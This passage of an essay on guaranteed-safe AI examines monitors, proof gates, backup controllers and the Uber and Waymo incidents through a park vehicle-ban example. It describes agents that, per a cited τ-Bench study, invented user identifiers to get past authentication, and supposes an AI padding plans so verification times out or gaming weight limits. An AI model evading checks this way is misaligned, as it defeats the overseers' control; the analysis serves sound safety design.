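$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

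At 17:55 the verdict is inconclusive. If a mower enters at 17:57, it becomes permanently false. If the warden reports at 18:03 and no vehicle has entered, it becomes permanently true. Bauer and colleagues argue that using only true and false would mislead people, because a tester needs to distinguish a rule that the system has satisfied from one that it has not broken yet. They also show how to turn any rule in this logic into a small program that gives its verdict as early as possible.

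For some rules, the monitor can never return a verdict of true. "No vehicle ever enters while the park is open" stays inconclusive for as long as the system obeys it, because a vehicle could still enter later. For other rules, the monitor can never return either true or false. If a rule requires someone to eventually remove every machine that breaks down, a broken cart that has blocked the path for a month doesn't violate it, because someone may still remove it. If the rule sets a deadline of one hour, the monitor can detect a violation. Bauer and colleagues extend their method to a logic with clock times, which can express such deadlines.

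The verdict "inconclusive" covers only uncertainty about the future, so it doesn't fit the exoskeleton. Bauer and colleagues assume that every basic term, such as "a vehicle enters", is already true or false in each state. When the visitor walks in at 11:00, the abstraction map records that a powered machine of 32 kg has entered, and the monitor returns "false" at once. If she waited at the entrance for an hour, the monitor would have more observations, but none of them would help decide whether the city's ban should cover her.

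The engineers could represent doubt about a term separately. If something flags that the exoskeleton may or may not count as a vehicle, they can run the monitor twice, once treating it as a vehicle and once not. When she leaves the loan desk at 18:10, after closing time, both runs allow her to enter, so the doubt makes no difference. At 11:00 the runs give different verdicts, and someone has to decide what the rule covers. The method still depends on the flag, and a monitor can flag a case only if it looks unusual in the monitor's data.

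### Strange cases and ordinary-looking ones

Some unforeseen cases do look unusual. The lighter exoskeleton has an inventory weight of 20 kg but, with its wearer, weighs 95 kg on the entrance scale. No mower or cart gains 75 kg between the depot and the entrance, so a monitor that compares the two weights will raise an alarm, even without any concept of an exoskeleton.

The drone, by contrast, produces observations that fit the model. On the flat map, a drone hovering three metres above the lawn has the same coordinates as a mower parked on the grass below it, and both have a speed of zero. If the system uses satellite positions, it reports a vehicle on the lawn but gives no sign that it is in the air. A monitor that reads only the model's entries is a predicate on states, so it can flag the drone only by flagging every parked mower as well.

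A second source of data can reveal that an ordinary-looking case is unusual. If the park also has sensors at its entrances, a monitor can flag the drone as a machine that is on the lawn but never came through an entrance. Engineers can add this check without thinking of drones, because it only requires two measurements of the same thing to agree.

They could also train a monitor to flag camera images unlike those in its training data. This might catch the drone and the exoskeleton, depending on which features the network has learned to extract. A network that identifies machines by their outline and ignores the gap between machine and ground may treat the drone as a small cart. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently incorrect in novel situations, which are the situations the monitor is meant to flag.

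How strange a case looks is also a poor guide to whether it matters. A mower decorated with tinsel for the Christmas market is unlike anything in the training images, but the rule clearly covers it. A robotic mower with its blades spinning among people on the grass does matter, even though it may look entirely familiar.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 falls outside the model, and that the monitor catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm for 1% of ordinary plans. These are invented figures, and the second may seem low. Over a million plans, the results are as follows:

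| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the model | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Within the model | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (about 0.9%) are true. At five minutes per alarm, staff will work more than nine hours for each genuine case, and they will probably start dismissing alarms long before that.

A more sensitive monitor would barely help with this. Even if it caught all 100 cases, only about 1% of alarms would be true. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% of ordinary plans instead would raise that share to about 47%. The engineers could try to do this by acting only when two monitors agree. If the monitors' errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about 100, but the pair would catch only 81 of the 100 real cases.

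The 90% detection rate is also hard to measure. Engineers can stage a hundred unusual arrivals and count the alarms, but they can stage only cases they have thought of. If the monitor catches nearly every case that looks strange and misses every one that looks ordinary, the measured rate depends mostly on how many of each kind they staged.

### The collision in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, at 21:58 on 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. A fear of false alarms had contributed to its design. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

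The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
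| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that an object in the class "other" was standing still.

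A correct classification would have helped, but the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if it classified them consistently. The NTSB found that the design made no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. Yet Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it. Jaywalking was therefore not unforeseen in the way that the exoskeleton was, since the company's operators knew about it even though the software's model of pedestrian behavior did not include it.

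A monitor of the operational design domain probably would not have raised an alarm. Uber restricted testing to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and conditions without heavy rain or snow. The car was on a mapped route, on a dry road, at about 44 mph. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The changing classifications were nevertheless a warning. An object does not turn from a vehicle into a bicycle within seconds, so a monitor could have raised an alarm when an object's class changed. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped in time. Within those 3.5 seconds, the classification had changed several times. Whether such an alarm would have been practical depends on how often the software reclassified harmless objects.

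The class "other" shows how a system can record uncertainty and then discard it. It meant "unknown object", which was accurate. But the next step of the program treated an unknown object as stationary, so the software made a definite and false prediction that the object would not move.

When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and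 get worse as failures become rarer.

Uber later made the software keep an object's earlier positions after a reclassification, added jaywalking as a possible goal and removed the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. Better tracking had probably made the delay unnecessary, which suggests engineers should try to improve the data a monitor receives before making the monitor slower to respond.

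### How often the model is wrong

If a monitor misses some cases, the guarantee has to allow for them. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ does this, where ε caps the chance of a model error at each of n steps. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000,

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

This is a minimum, because a policy can stay safe while the model is wrong, for instance if a mower takes an unexpected route through an empty street.

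The bound comes from multiplying the chance that the model is right at the first step by the chance that it is right at the second, given that it was right at the first, and so on. It therefore needs ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been no error so far*. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the most that follows is

$$1 - n\varepsilon = 1 - 10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0$$

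Suppose a travelling circus will visit the park on exactly one of the next 10,000 days, with every day equally likely. The model has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong on any particular day, but it is certain to be wrong once. Suppose instead that there is a 0.0001 chance that the park's map is wrong throughout, and that it is otherwise always right. The chance of error on each day is the same, but the model has a 99.99% chance of being right on all 10,000 days. Errors of this second kind do occur. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, in which an assumption about the surroundings was false.

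Engineers also need a value for ε, which they can estimate from records for familiar errors. If the model has been right for 30,000 independent steps, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. But the records include only errors that somebody noticed, so a drone that the system logged as a parked mower would appear as a success.

Engineers can estimate the chance that the next arrival will be a new kind of machine without having to imagine what it might be. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the gatekeeper's log has 100,000 arrivals and ten kinds of machine appear in it only once, the estimated chance is 10 in 100,000, or 0.0001.

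However, the method assumes that future arrivals come from the same mixture as past ones. A new product changes the mixture, and so does an AI that searches for machines that pass the rule. The method also needs a log that distinguishes between kinds of machine, which a list of masses and power sources does not do. And a new kind of machine may still fit the model, so the method does not quite estimate ε.

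Dalrymple and colleagues address the general worry about inaccurate models partly by building the uncertainty into the guarantee. Designers can use a probability distribution over several models, and a less reliable model then yields a weaker guarantee. This works for doubts the designers can describe, but a distribution over flat maps of the park, however many, gives no probability to a machine that flies. The engineers could reserve some probability for "none of these models". They would have to choose the amount by judgement, but a regulator could see the number and dispute it.

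They also argue that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument has some force for harm from deliberate plans, but less for accidents. An AI can deliver parcels reliably without predicting what its carts will do to a visitor in an exoskeleton, because her safety does not affect the deliveries. Even if an AI did contain an accurate model, it would help the engineers only if they could extract and audit it.

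They also make a more practical proposal, to certify the system for a limited period and require it to pass verification again before it continues. Over 100 steps, an ε of 0.0001 leaves a guarantee of 99%. But after a hundred such periods, or 10,000 steps, the guarantee falls to the same 37% unless the engineers use the breaks to find and correct errors in the model. The park's engineers could, for example, use each break to review the monitor's alarms and walk round the lawn, comparing it with the system's records.

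## What the gate does when it has no verdict

Engineers must decide in advance what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, for example about a mower that is moving too fast, and what the gate does with a plan that arrives without a valid certificate. In the simplest design, the gate refuses any such plan, so it treats a harmless plan whose proof took eleven seconds when the limit was ten the same way as a plan that would certainly hurt someone.

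### Four reasons for a missing certificate

A certificate can be missing because the action is unsafe in the model. If the mower is to depart at 17:40, for example, a solver can return a counterexample in which it arrives at 17:52, while the park is open. The AI should then propose a later departure.

The proof search can also run out of time. Suppose the AI proposes sending thirty carts through the same streets at once, and the engineers allow ten seconds per plan. The search finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in that time. More computing time might help, as might a simpler plan that sends the carts one by one.

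In other cases the proof would be easy, but the premises are in doubt. The lighter exoskeleton, for example, is listed at 20 kg in the inventory but registered 95 kg on the entrance scale. A certificate exists if the inventory figure is the right one to use, but not if the scale reading is. Searching longer for a proof won't settle which is right, but an employee who checks the scale can see that it weighed the wearer too.

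Or the model may have no way to express the case, as with the drone on the flat map. The engineers have to add height to the model, because measuring the drone's coordinates again won't help. Until they do, a person has to decide about drones.

To tell why it has no verdict, the gate has to do more than check certificates. It can start a search for a counterexample alongside the search for a proof. A counterexample shows that the action is unsafe in the model. If neither search finds anything by the deadline, there was too little time. A monitor has to raise any doubts about the premises. Gaps in the model are the hardest to notice, because the abstraction map would have to report what it could not turn into an entry.

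Even a gate that does all this will mishandle some unforeseen cases. It puts the 32 kg exoskeleton under "unsafe in the model", and because the fast 25 kg cart has a certificate, the gate never checks for a reason. Sorting the reasons helps with an unforeseen case only if the case disrupts the proof search, the measurements or the translation into entries.

### Amazon's seven results

Amazon sells a checker that does separate these outcomes. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's rules, for example on parental leave. Language models translate the question and the answer into formal logic, and a solver then tests the answer against the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* contrasts this with Amazon's content filters, which "act as binary gates" and either block or allow. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning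 checks concepts*, each finding has one of seven types, with a different recommended response:

| Result | What it means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claim | Show the answer and log the proof |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Withhold the answer or have the chatbot rewrite it |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts nobody has stated | Ask for the missing facts or add a caveat |
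| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | Check the input, then the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The models translated the text differently | Ask the user what they meant, or describe the variables better |
| Too complex | The input exceeded the checker's capacity | Split up the input or simplify the rules |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Add variables, or filter out the text if it is off-topic |

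If the park used these types, the 17:40 departure would be invalid. A departure at 17:47 would be satisfiable, because the mower might arrive before or after 18:00, and the gate could request a better estimate of the mower's speed. The case with thirty carts would be too complex.

The overall result for an answer is its worst finding, and AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim. That makes sense, because if the translation is wrong, the solver has checked a different sentence. But the ranking omits two of the seven finding types, including "no translations", so a developer who looks only at the overall result could miss a sentence that the checker never examined.

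AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have a variable for doctor's notes but none for whether a note is genuine, the checker may return "valid". It will probably also list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated text, which the documentation advises developers to treat as a warning.

The park's sensors give no such warning. Someone can still read a sentence that doesn't fit the model's variables, but a satellite position contains no word like "hovering" for them to notice. The engineers could imitate the warning by having a second program describe each camera image in ordinary language and list whatever the model has no variable for.

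AWS also recommends adding a value such as "other" to a category if its listed values might not cover everything. Engineers would then have to write a cautious rule for "other". Uber's software in Tempe had a class like this and assumed that objects in it were standing still.

### Four defaults

A gate that allows whatever it cannot prove unsafe would let the thirty carts go. Park keepers treat visitors this way and don't make them prove that a picnic basket is harmless. This is risky with a capable AI because plans that are hard to analyse get through. If the AI has delivery targets, it may learn to add detours to a dangerous plan so that the ten seconds run out before the gate can prove the plan unsafe.

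Refusing any plan that lacks a proof, the usual default for a proof gate, reverses that incentive because the AI now gains from plans that are simple to prove. The drawback is that every weakness in the proof search, the sensors and the model causes refusals.

The engineers can instead switch to a simpler backup controller, or the gate can refer the decision to a person. Referral is the only one of the four options that can take into account that the object is a drone, because the person can look up and see it. It works only if she knows how to read the rule and has the authority to decide.

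Asking is never a complete default, though, because the machine has to do something until the answer comes. The engineers therefore have to combine asking with one of the other three defaults. Waiting is harmless for a mower in its depot, but a cart that waits in the middle of a road may be in the way.

### Backup controllers

In ARIA's original thesis, Dalrymple asks for a "backup" policy that takes over when verification of the high-performance policy fails. The backup performs the task less well, but has a stronger guarantee of meeting the safety specification in a wider variety of situations.

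Dalrymple and colleagues note that operators could disable the AI if a monitor finds signs that the world model is wrong, but that disabling a self-driving car's controller at speed would be dangerous. They therefore want a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. The backup can have several levels, each with its own, more restricted specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

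The park mower's first backup could be to lift its blades and drive home at 2 km/h, stopping whenever anything comes within three metres. If a sensor fails, a second backup could cut the power. Neither depends on the definition of "vehicle" or the park's closing time. Using fewer terms seems to be the main advantage of a backup in unforeseen cases, because each term in a rule may fit a new case badly. "Anything within three metres" covers a visitor in an exoskeleton, a dog and a machine that nobody has invented yet. But if the distance sensor is at knee height, it can still miss a person lying in the grass.

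The design is older than guaranteed safe AI. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to let engineers use complicated controllers they could not verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches control from the advanced controller to a simple baseline controller before the advanced one can cause a violation. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

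The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose that a cart drives towards the park entrance at v = 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), that the baseline controller brakes at b = 3 m/s², and that the decision module checks every τ = 0.5 s. To be sure of stopping outside, it must switch at least this far away:

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 5.6 + 20.6 \approx 26\ \text{m}$$

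If a monitor raises its alarm when the cart is 15 m away, the backup can only slow the cart before it enters. On wet leaves, where the cart might brake at only 2 m/s², the stopping distance rises to about 36 m. The backup therefore also depends on assumptions, and an unforeseen leaf-covered path can break its guarantee.

After a false alarm, the engineers also need a way back. In the traditional design, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out, the baseline controller stays in control forever once it has taken over, and there is relatively little work on returning control. If a monitor raises false alarms about 1% of ordinary plans, and each alarm triggers a permanent switch, half of the park's machines will be in backup mode after 69 plans:

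$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

The original Simplex design also requires engineers to trust both the baseline controller and the decision module. Mehmood (2021) removes the need to trust the baseline controller, so it can be opaque too, but it must supply a sequence of commands that leads to safety. The decision module accepts the advanced controller's next command only if such a sequence can safely follow it, then stores the sequence. If the next check fails, the system carries out the stored commands.

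A proof gate could work the same way, by certifying each action together with a way to stop afterwards. When the proof search for the thirty carts times out, every cart already moving would still have a certified plan for pulling over. This works well when time runs short, because the stored plan's premises are as good as they were a moment ago. If the premises are in doubt, the stored plan helps only if it relies on weaker ones. A case the model cannot express may cause both the advanced plan and the stored plan to fail, since both proofs use the same map.

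### When refusal causes harm

Refusing a plan can be unsafe, but people tend to miss this because they picture a machine standing still somewhere harmless. Suppose a mower is on the lawn at 7:50, ten minutes before opening. The AI proposes a way out, the proof search times out, and the gate refuses the plan. The 180 kg mower is then still on the lawn when visitors walk in at 8:00.

A refusal is more serious when someone needs the machine. For example, if a visitor collapses on the lawn at 14:00 and the AI proposes to send a 35 kg powered cart with a defibrillator, the gate refuses because the cart is a vehicle and the park is open. The specification treats a vehicle's entry as a violation, but not a death that the vehicle could have prevented.

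Whether a specification about harm would solve this depends largely on what it compares. The example in Dalrymple's thesis limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose the visitor will certainly die without the cart and has a 40% chance of surviving with it, and the cart has a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring a bystander.

If the cart stays in the depot, the AI does nothing, so nobody can be worse off than if it had done nothing. The probability in the formula is zero and refusal passes. If the cart goes, the visitor doesn't count as a victim of the AI even if she dies, because she would have died anyway. The bystander does count:

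$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.0002 > 0.0001$$

This risk to bystanders is over the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the gate must refuse. If the risk had been 1 in 20,000, the formula would have permitted the rescue but not required it. Her 40% chance of survival does not affect the result in either case.

The thesis asks for a particular focus on harm that comes from within the system itself. This is a good way to write a specification, partly because it sets a narrower task than preventing every harm the system could prevent. It also keeps an AI from offsetting injuries against lives saved, which would let an optimistic forecast of its own usefulness justify many injuries. English law similarly holds people liable for injuring a stranger but imposes no general duty to rescue one.

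The engineers still have to define "doing nothing", which is difficult for a machine in motion. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a pedestrian. If doing nothing means sending no commands, the cart rolls on and hits him. Because he would have been hit anyway, the formula doesn't count him when the AI steers the cart into him. Defining "doing nothing" as braking to a stop avoids this, because the AI's action is then compared with a safe backup rather than with having no controller.

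The city could make refusal a possible violation by adding a duty, such as "when someone calls for a defibrillator, it arrives within five minutes". The duty conflicts with the vehicle ban, so the engineers would also have to rank the two. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a format for this in their self-driving example, a "rulebook" whose rules have an order of priority. The gate could then clear the cart because it breaks only the lower-ranked rule. However, the engineers would also have to define what counts as a call for a defibrillator before an AI finds it useful to make such a call itself.

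### What each mistake costs

The choice between allowing, refusing and asking depends on how likely harm is and how much each mistake costs. Suppose that the city puts the cost of a wrong permission at 1,000, of a wrong refusal at 50 and of a question at 5, and that the person always answers correctly. Let p be the probability that the action deserves refusal, given everything the gate knows. The expected costs are

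$$\text{allow} = 1000p \qquad \text{refuse} = 50(1-p) \qquad \text{ask} = 5$$

Without the option of asking, allowing is cheaper than refusing when

$$1000p < 50(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{50}{1050} \approx 4.8\%$$

Asking beats allowing when p is above 0.5% and beats refusing when p is below 90%. Some values show how the costs change:

| Probability of harm | Allow | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
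|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 5 | Allow |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 5 | Ask |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 5 | Ask |
| 95% | 950 | 2.5 | 5 | Refuse |

If the loss from a wrong refusal is 500 instead of 50, as it might be when a disabled visitor cannot reach the lawn, allowing is better than refusing until the probability that the machine should be refused reaches 500/1,500, or about 33%. If the city could not ask anyone, it would therefore prefer to admit a machine with a one in four chance that it should be refused. The threshold would be even higher for the defibrillator cart.

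Because of these thresholds, the four reasons for a missing certificate call for different defaults. A counterexample from a model that has been reliable for mowers means that p is high, so the gate should refuse. A timeout is weak evidence about the plan. If plans of this kind are harmful 1% of the time, p is still about 1%, and the expected loss from refusing is five times that from allowing. When the premises are in doubt, weighing again may carry a smaller loss than asking a question and can move p close to 0 or 1.

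Nobody has a good estimate of p for a case that the model cannot express. But the engineers only need to believe that p is between 0.5% and 90%, the range in which asking has the lowest expected loss.

The estimate for timeouts also assumes that the AI does not react to the default. If the gate allows plans that time out and the AI learns to exploit this, the share of harmful plans among them, p, could rise from 1% to 20%, and the expected harm from allowing a timed-out plan would rise from 10 to 200. The engineers should recalculate p after they change the default instead of relying on old records.

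People make mistakes too. If the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whatever the case, the expected cost of asking becomes

$$5 + 0.05\,\big(1000p + 50(1-p)\big)$$

Asking then has the lowest expected loss only when the probability that the machine is dangerous is between about 0.8% and 44%. Above 44%, the risk of the person wrongly admitting a dangerous machine outweighs the benefit of correcting mistaken refusals.

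The loss from asking a question also matters. In this example, even a perfect answer reduces the expected loss by at most about 48, which is the expected loss of the better of the other two options when p is 4.8%. At p = 1%, the reduction is at most 10. If people have to queue for an answer, the loss from asking can rise well above these values even if nobody changes the rule that tells the machine to ask.

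### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis faced a similar situation on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

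According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 17:00 the cars' requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. The cars wait until somebody answers, so some of them stayed at dark intersections. The company suspended its service at about 17:55.

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These numbers don't show how often a remote worker answered "no", so we can't tell from them how many dangerous crossings the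 questions prevented.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more serious consequences. It reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo counted only 829 cars in the area.

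CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's entire fleet. If each question takes 30 seconds, which is a guess, they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 questions a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If the number of questions rises by less than a quarter, to 160 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait almost a minute and a half.

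The outage produced so many questions because all the cars had the same problem at once. A cost of 5 per question is realistic when one machine in the city meets something odd, but not when one event creates hundreds of odd cases together, which is also when other people most need the roads. The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency dispatchers called the company's line for first responders 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes.

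Waymo had foreseen dark signals and written a rule for them, but its procedure did not provide for so many. Stopping to ask is the cautious choice for a single car that is unsure, but several cars doing so at the same intersections can block an ambulance. A certificate that covers one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because each car behaves as its designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar distinction when he told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

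Waymo's repairs fit the calculation above. Staff now get an alert when questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. One human judgement about the outage then replaces hundreds about separate intersections. The park's engineers could group questions in the same way. If forty visitors in exoskeletons arrive for a charity walk, the loan desk should receive one question about exoskeletons instead of forty about 32 kg machines.

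Others wanted changes to the fallback itself. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff could answer more questions before the queue started to grow, although a large enough event could still exceed their capacity. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed rules that require one. If he is right, pulling over to wait would have been better than stopping in an intersection, at least where the kerb was free.

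### Blocked steps and finished tasks

Even when a gate correctly blocks unsafe steps, the AI may not go on to complete the task safely. Dantas and colleagues report results on τ-Bench, a test in which AI agents carry out customer transactions under written policies. Enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax".

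The agents did not simply give up when a check stopped them. They invented user identifiers to get past authentication, or found another unsafe route to the same goal. Repeated attempts also wear down a filter that is not perfect. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts during a task, and the filter stops each with a probability of 94%, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all ten is

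$$0.94^{10} \approx 54\%$$

In the park, if the gate refuses an AI's 32 kg cart, the AI might take off a 5 kg lid and try again at 27 kg. A sound verifier doesn't let 6% of violations through, but it will pass the lighter cart every time because that cart satisfies the definition.

The result comes from one study of one kind of task, and Dantas and colleagues stress that other researchers need to replicate it. More capable agents might do better because they find the permitted route more often, or worse because they are better at finding gaps. The study still undermines the assumption that a series of correct refusals leads to a safe outcome.

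Agent-C, which uses a different kind of enforcement, had better results. It works while the language model is still writing its next action, and steers the model towards a compliant action instead of only blocking a non-compliant one. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. For the park's mower, the equivalent would be to replace a 17:47 departure with one at 17:49, so that even the fastest mower would arrive at 18:01. However, Agent-C replaces only one action at a time, and the survey found no system that could replace a longer stretch of a plan with a compliant one.

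Designers also have to choose how much the gate tells the AI about a refusal. AWS suggests sending the violated rules back to the chatbot so that it can correct its answer, and a dispatcher that learns "arrival possible at 17:59" can fix its plan at once. But an AI with delivery targets also learns from the same message exactly which limit it has to get under.

Dalrymple's thesis goes further and proposes using the verifier during training, so that the AI never tries actions the verifier would reject. This should produce fewer blocked steps, because the AI learns to work within the rule. The training also gives the AI a lot of practice at exploiting definitions such as the 30 kg limit, and once it has learned to stay just inside them, the gate will not block its actions.

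## Reading the rule for a new case: text, purpose and precedent

Suppose the gate refers the fast 25 kg delivery cart to a staff member at the loan desk. She can see that the cart is silent and does 40 km/h, but she must still decide whether "no vehicle may enter while the park is open" covers it. She could go by the rule's words, by what the city wanted the rule to achieve, or by how the park has treated similar machines. These approaches can lead to different answers, and an AI that took over her job would face the same choice.

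### Hart and Fuller in 1958

Hart thought an official needs only a rule's words to decide cases in its core, such as an ordinary car. He thought judges have to use discretion in the penumbra, deciding much as a legislator would. Schauer explains that the plain cases also supported Hart's legal positivism, the view that a rule can count as law whatever its moral merits. If an official can turn a car away without making a moral judgement, at least some law does not depend on morality.

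Fuller replied that even the plain cases depend on purpose. Anyone would call the memorial truck a vehicle, but he did not think this settled whether the rule kept it out. His other example was a railway station that forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there. A passenger who nods off on a bench while waiting for a late train breaks the rule.

Schauer prefers the example of the sleeping passenger because a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger is asleep on any definition. He also thinks Fuller's theory of language undermines Fuller's own examples. If the veterans had wanted a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have seen a difficulty. The truck raises one only because the word "vehicle" covers it before anyone asks about purpose.

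A rule's words have a meaning apart from its purpose, and following that meaning sometimes gives a bad result. Schauer distinguishes this from cases in which the words don't settle whether the rule applies, as with Waismann's gigantic cat. The exoskeleton is more like the sleeping passenger, because the 30 kg formula plainly covers it.

In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could use purpose or intent as well as wording to separate a rule's plain cases from its doubtful ones. Schauer takes the remaining dispute to be whether law has to work this way, as Fuller believed, or merely can. Schauer thinks it merely can, and American courts have decided cases both ways. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man who had murdered his grandfather stood to inherit under the plain words of New York's statute on wills, and the court refused to let him. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the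 Supreme Court applied the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish, although the majority conceded that this sacrificed great public benefits and millions of dollars. Congress amended the act the same year.

Schauer argues that courts may have to follow a rule's words even when the result is bad, so that judges, bureaucrats and police officers cannot change the rule whenever they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they know better. The city has the same reason to limit whoever interprets the rule for the gate.

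A gate also handles a different mix of cases from a court. Most drivers who see the sign turn round, and no judge hears about them. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn compared litigated cases to "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in relation to normal life. The park's gate checks every mower and van, so the formula alone will give an acceptable answer in most cases. The disagreement between Hart and Fuller matters for the few that remain, such as the cart.

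### How people apply a rule that misses its purpose

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, tested whether people who have to obey rules side with Hart or with Fuller. Participants judged, under varied conditions, whether someone had broken a rule. Both text and purpose affected their answers, but text had the stronger effect overall.

The moral purpose of a rule influenced participants' verdicts when conditions favoured spontaneous judgement, but they kept closer to the text when conditions favoured analysis. Struchiner and colleagues conclude that the dispute between textualists and purposivists partly reflects two broader ways of reasoning about norms, which vary between people and within one person.

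If this holds for officials, the same employee might admit the exoskeleton when she has a queue and refuse an identical one when she reviews the case at her desk. The city could reduce this inconsistency by telling staff in advance how to read the rule.

The experiments do not show which reading is better. They also concern whether somebody broke a rule, which is slightly different from whether to let her in. An employee could think the exoskeleton breaks the rule and still open the gate.

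### Going by the text

Following the text takes one step, which the gate already carries out. The cart is under the 30 kg limit, so it may enter.

But the park rule has two texts, the city's sentence and the engineers' formula. In ordinary English, a powered cart that delivers parcels is a vehicle, so the sentence, read literally, keeps it out. If the council adopted the sentence and the formula is only the engineers' translation, the sentence should prevail. If the council adopted the formula itself, "vehicle" has a technical meaning and the cart is allowed in. The city can avoid this dispute by recording which text is the rule, preferably before a manufacturer builds a cart to fit the formula.

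### Going by the purpose

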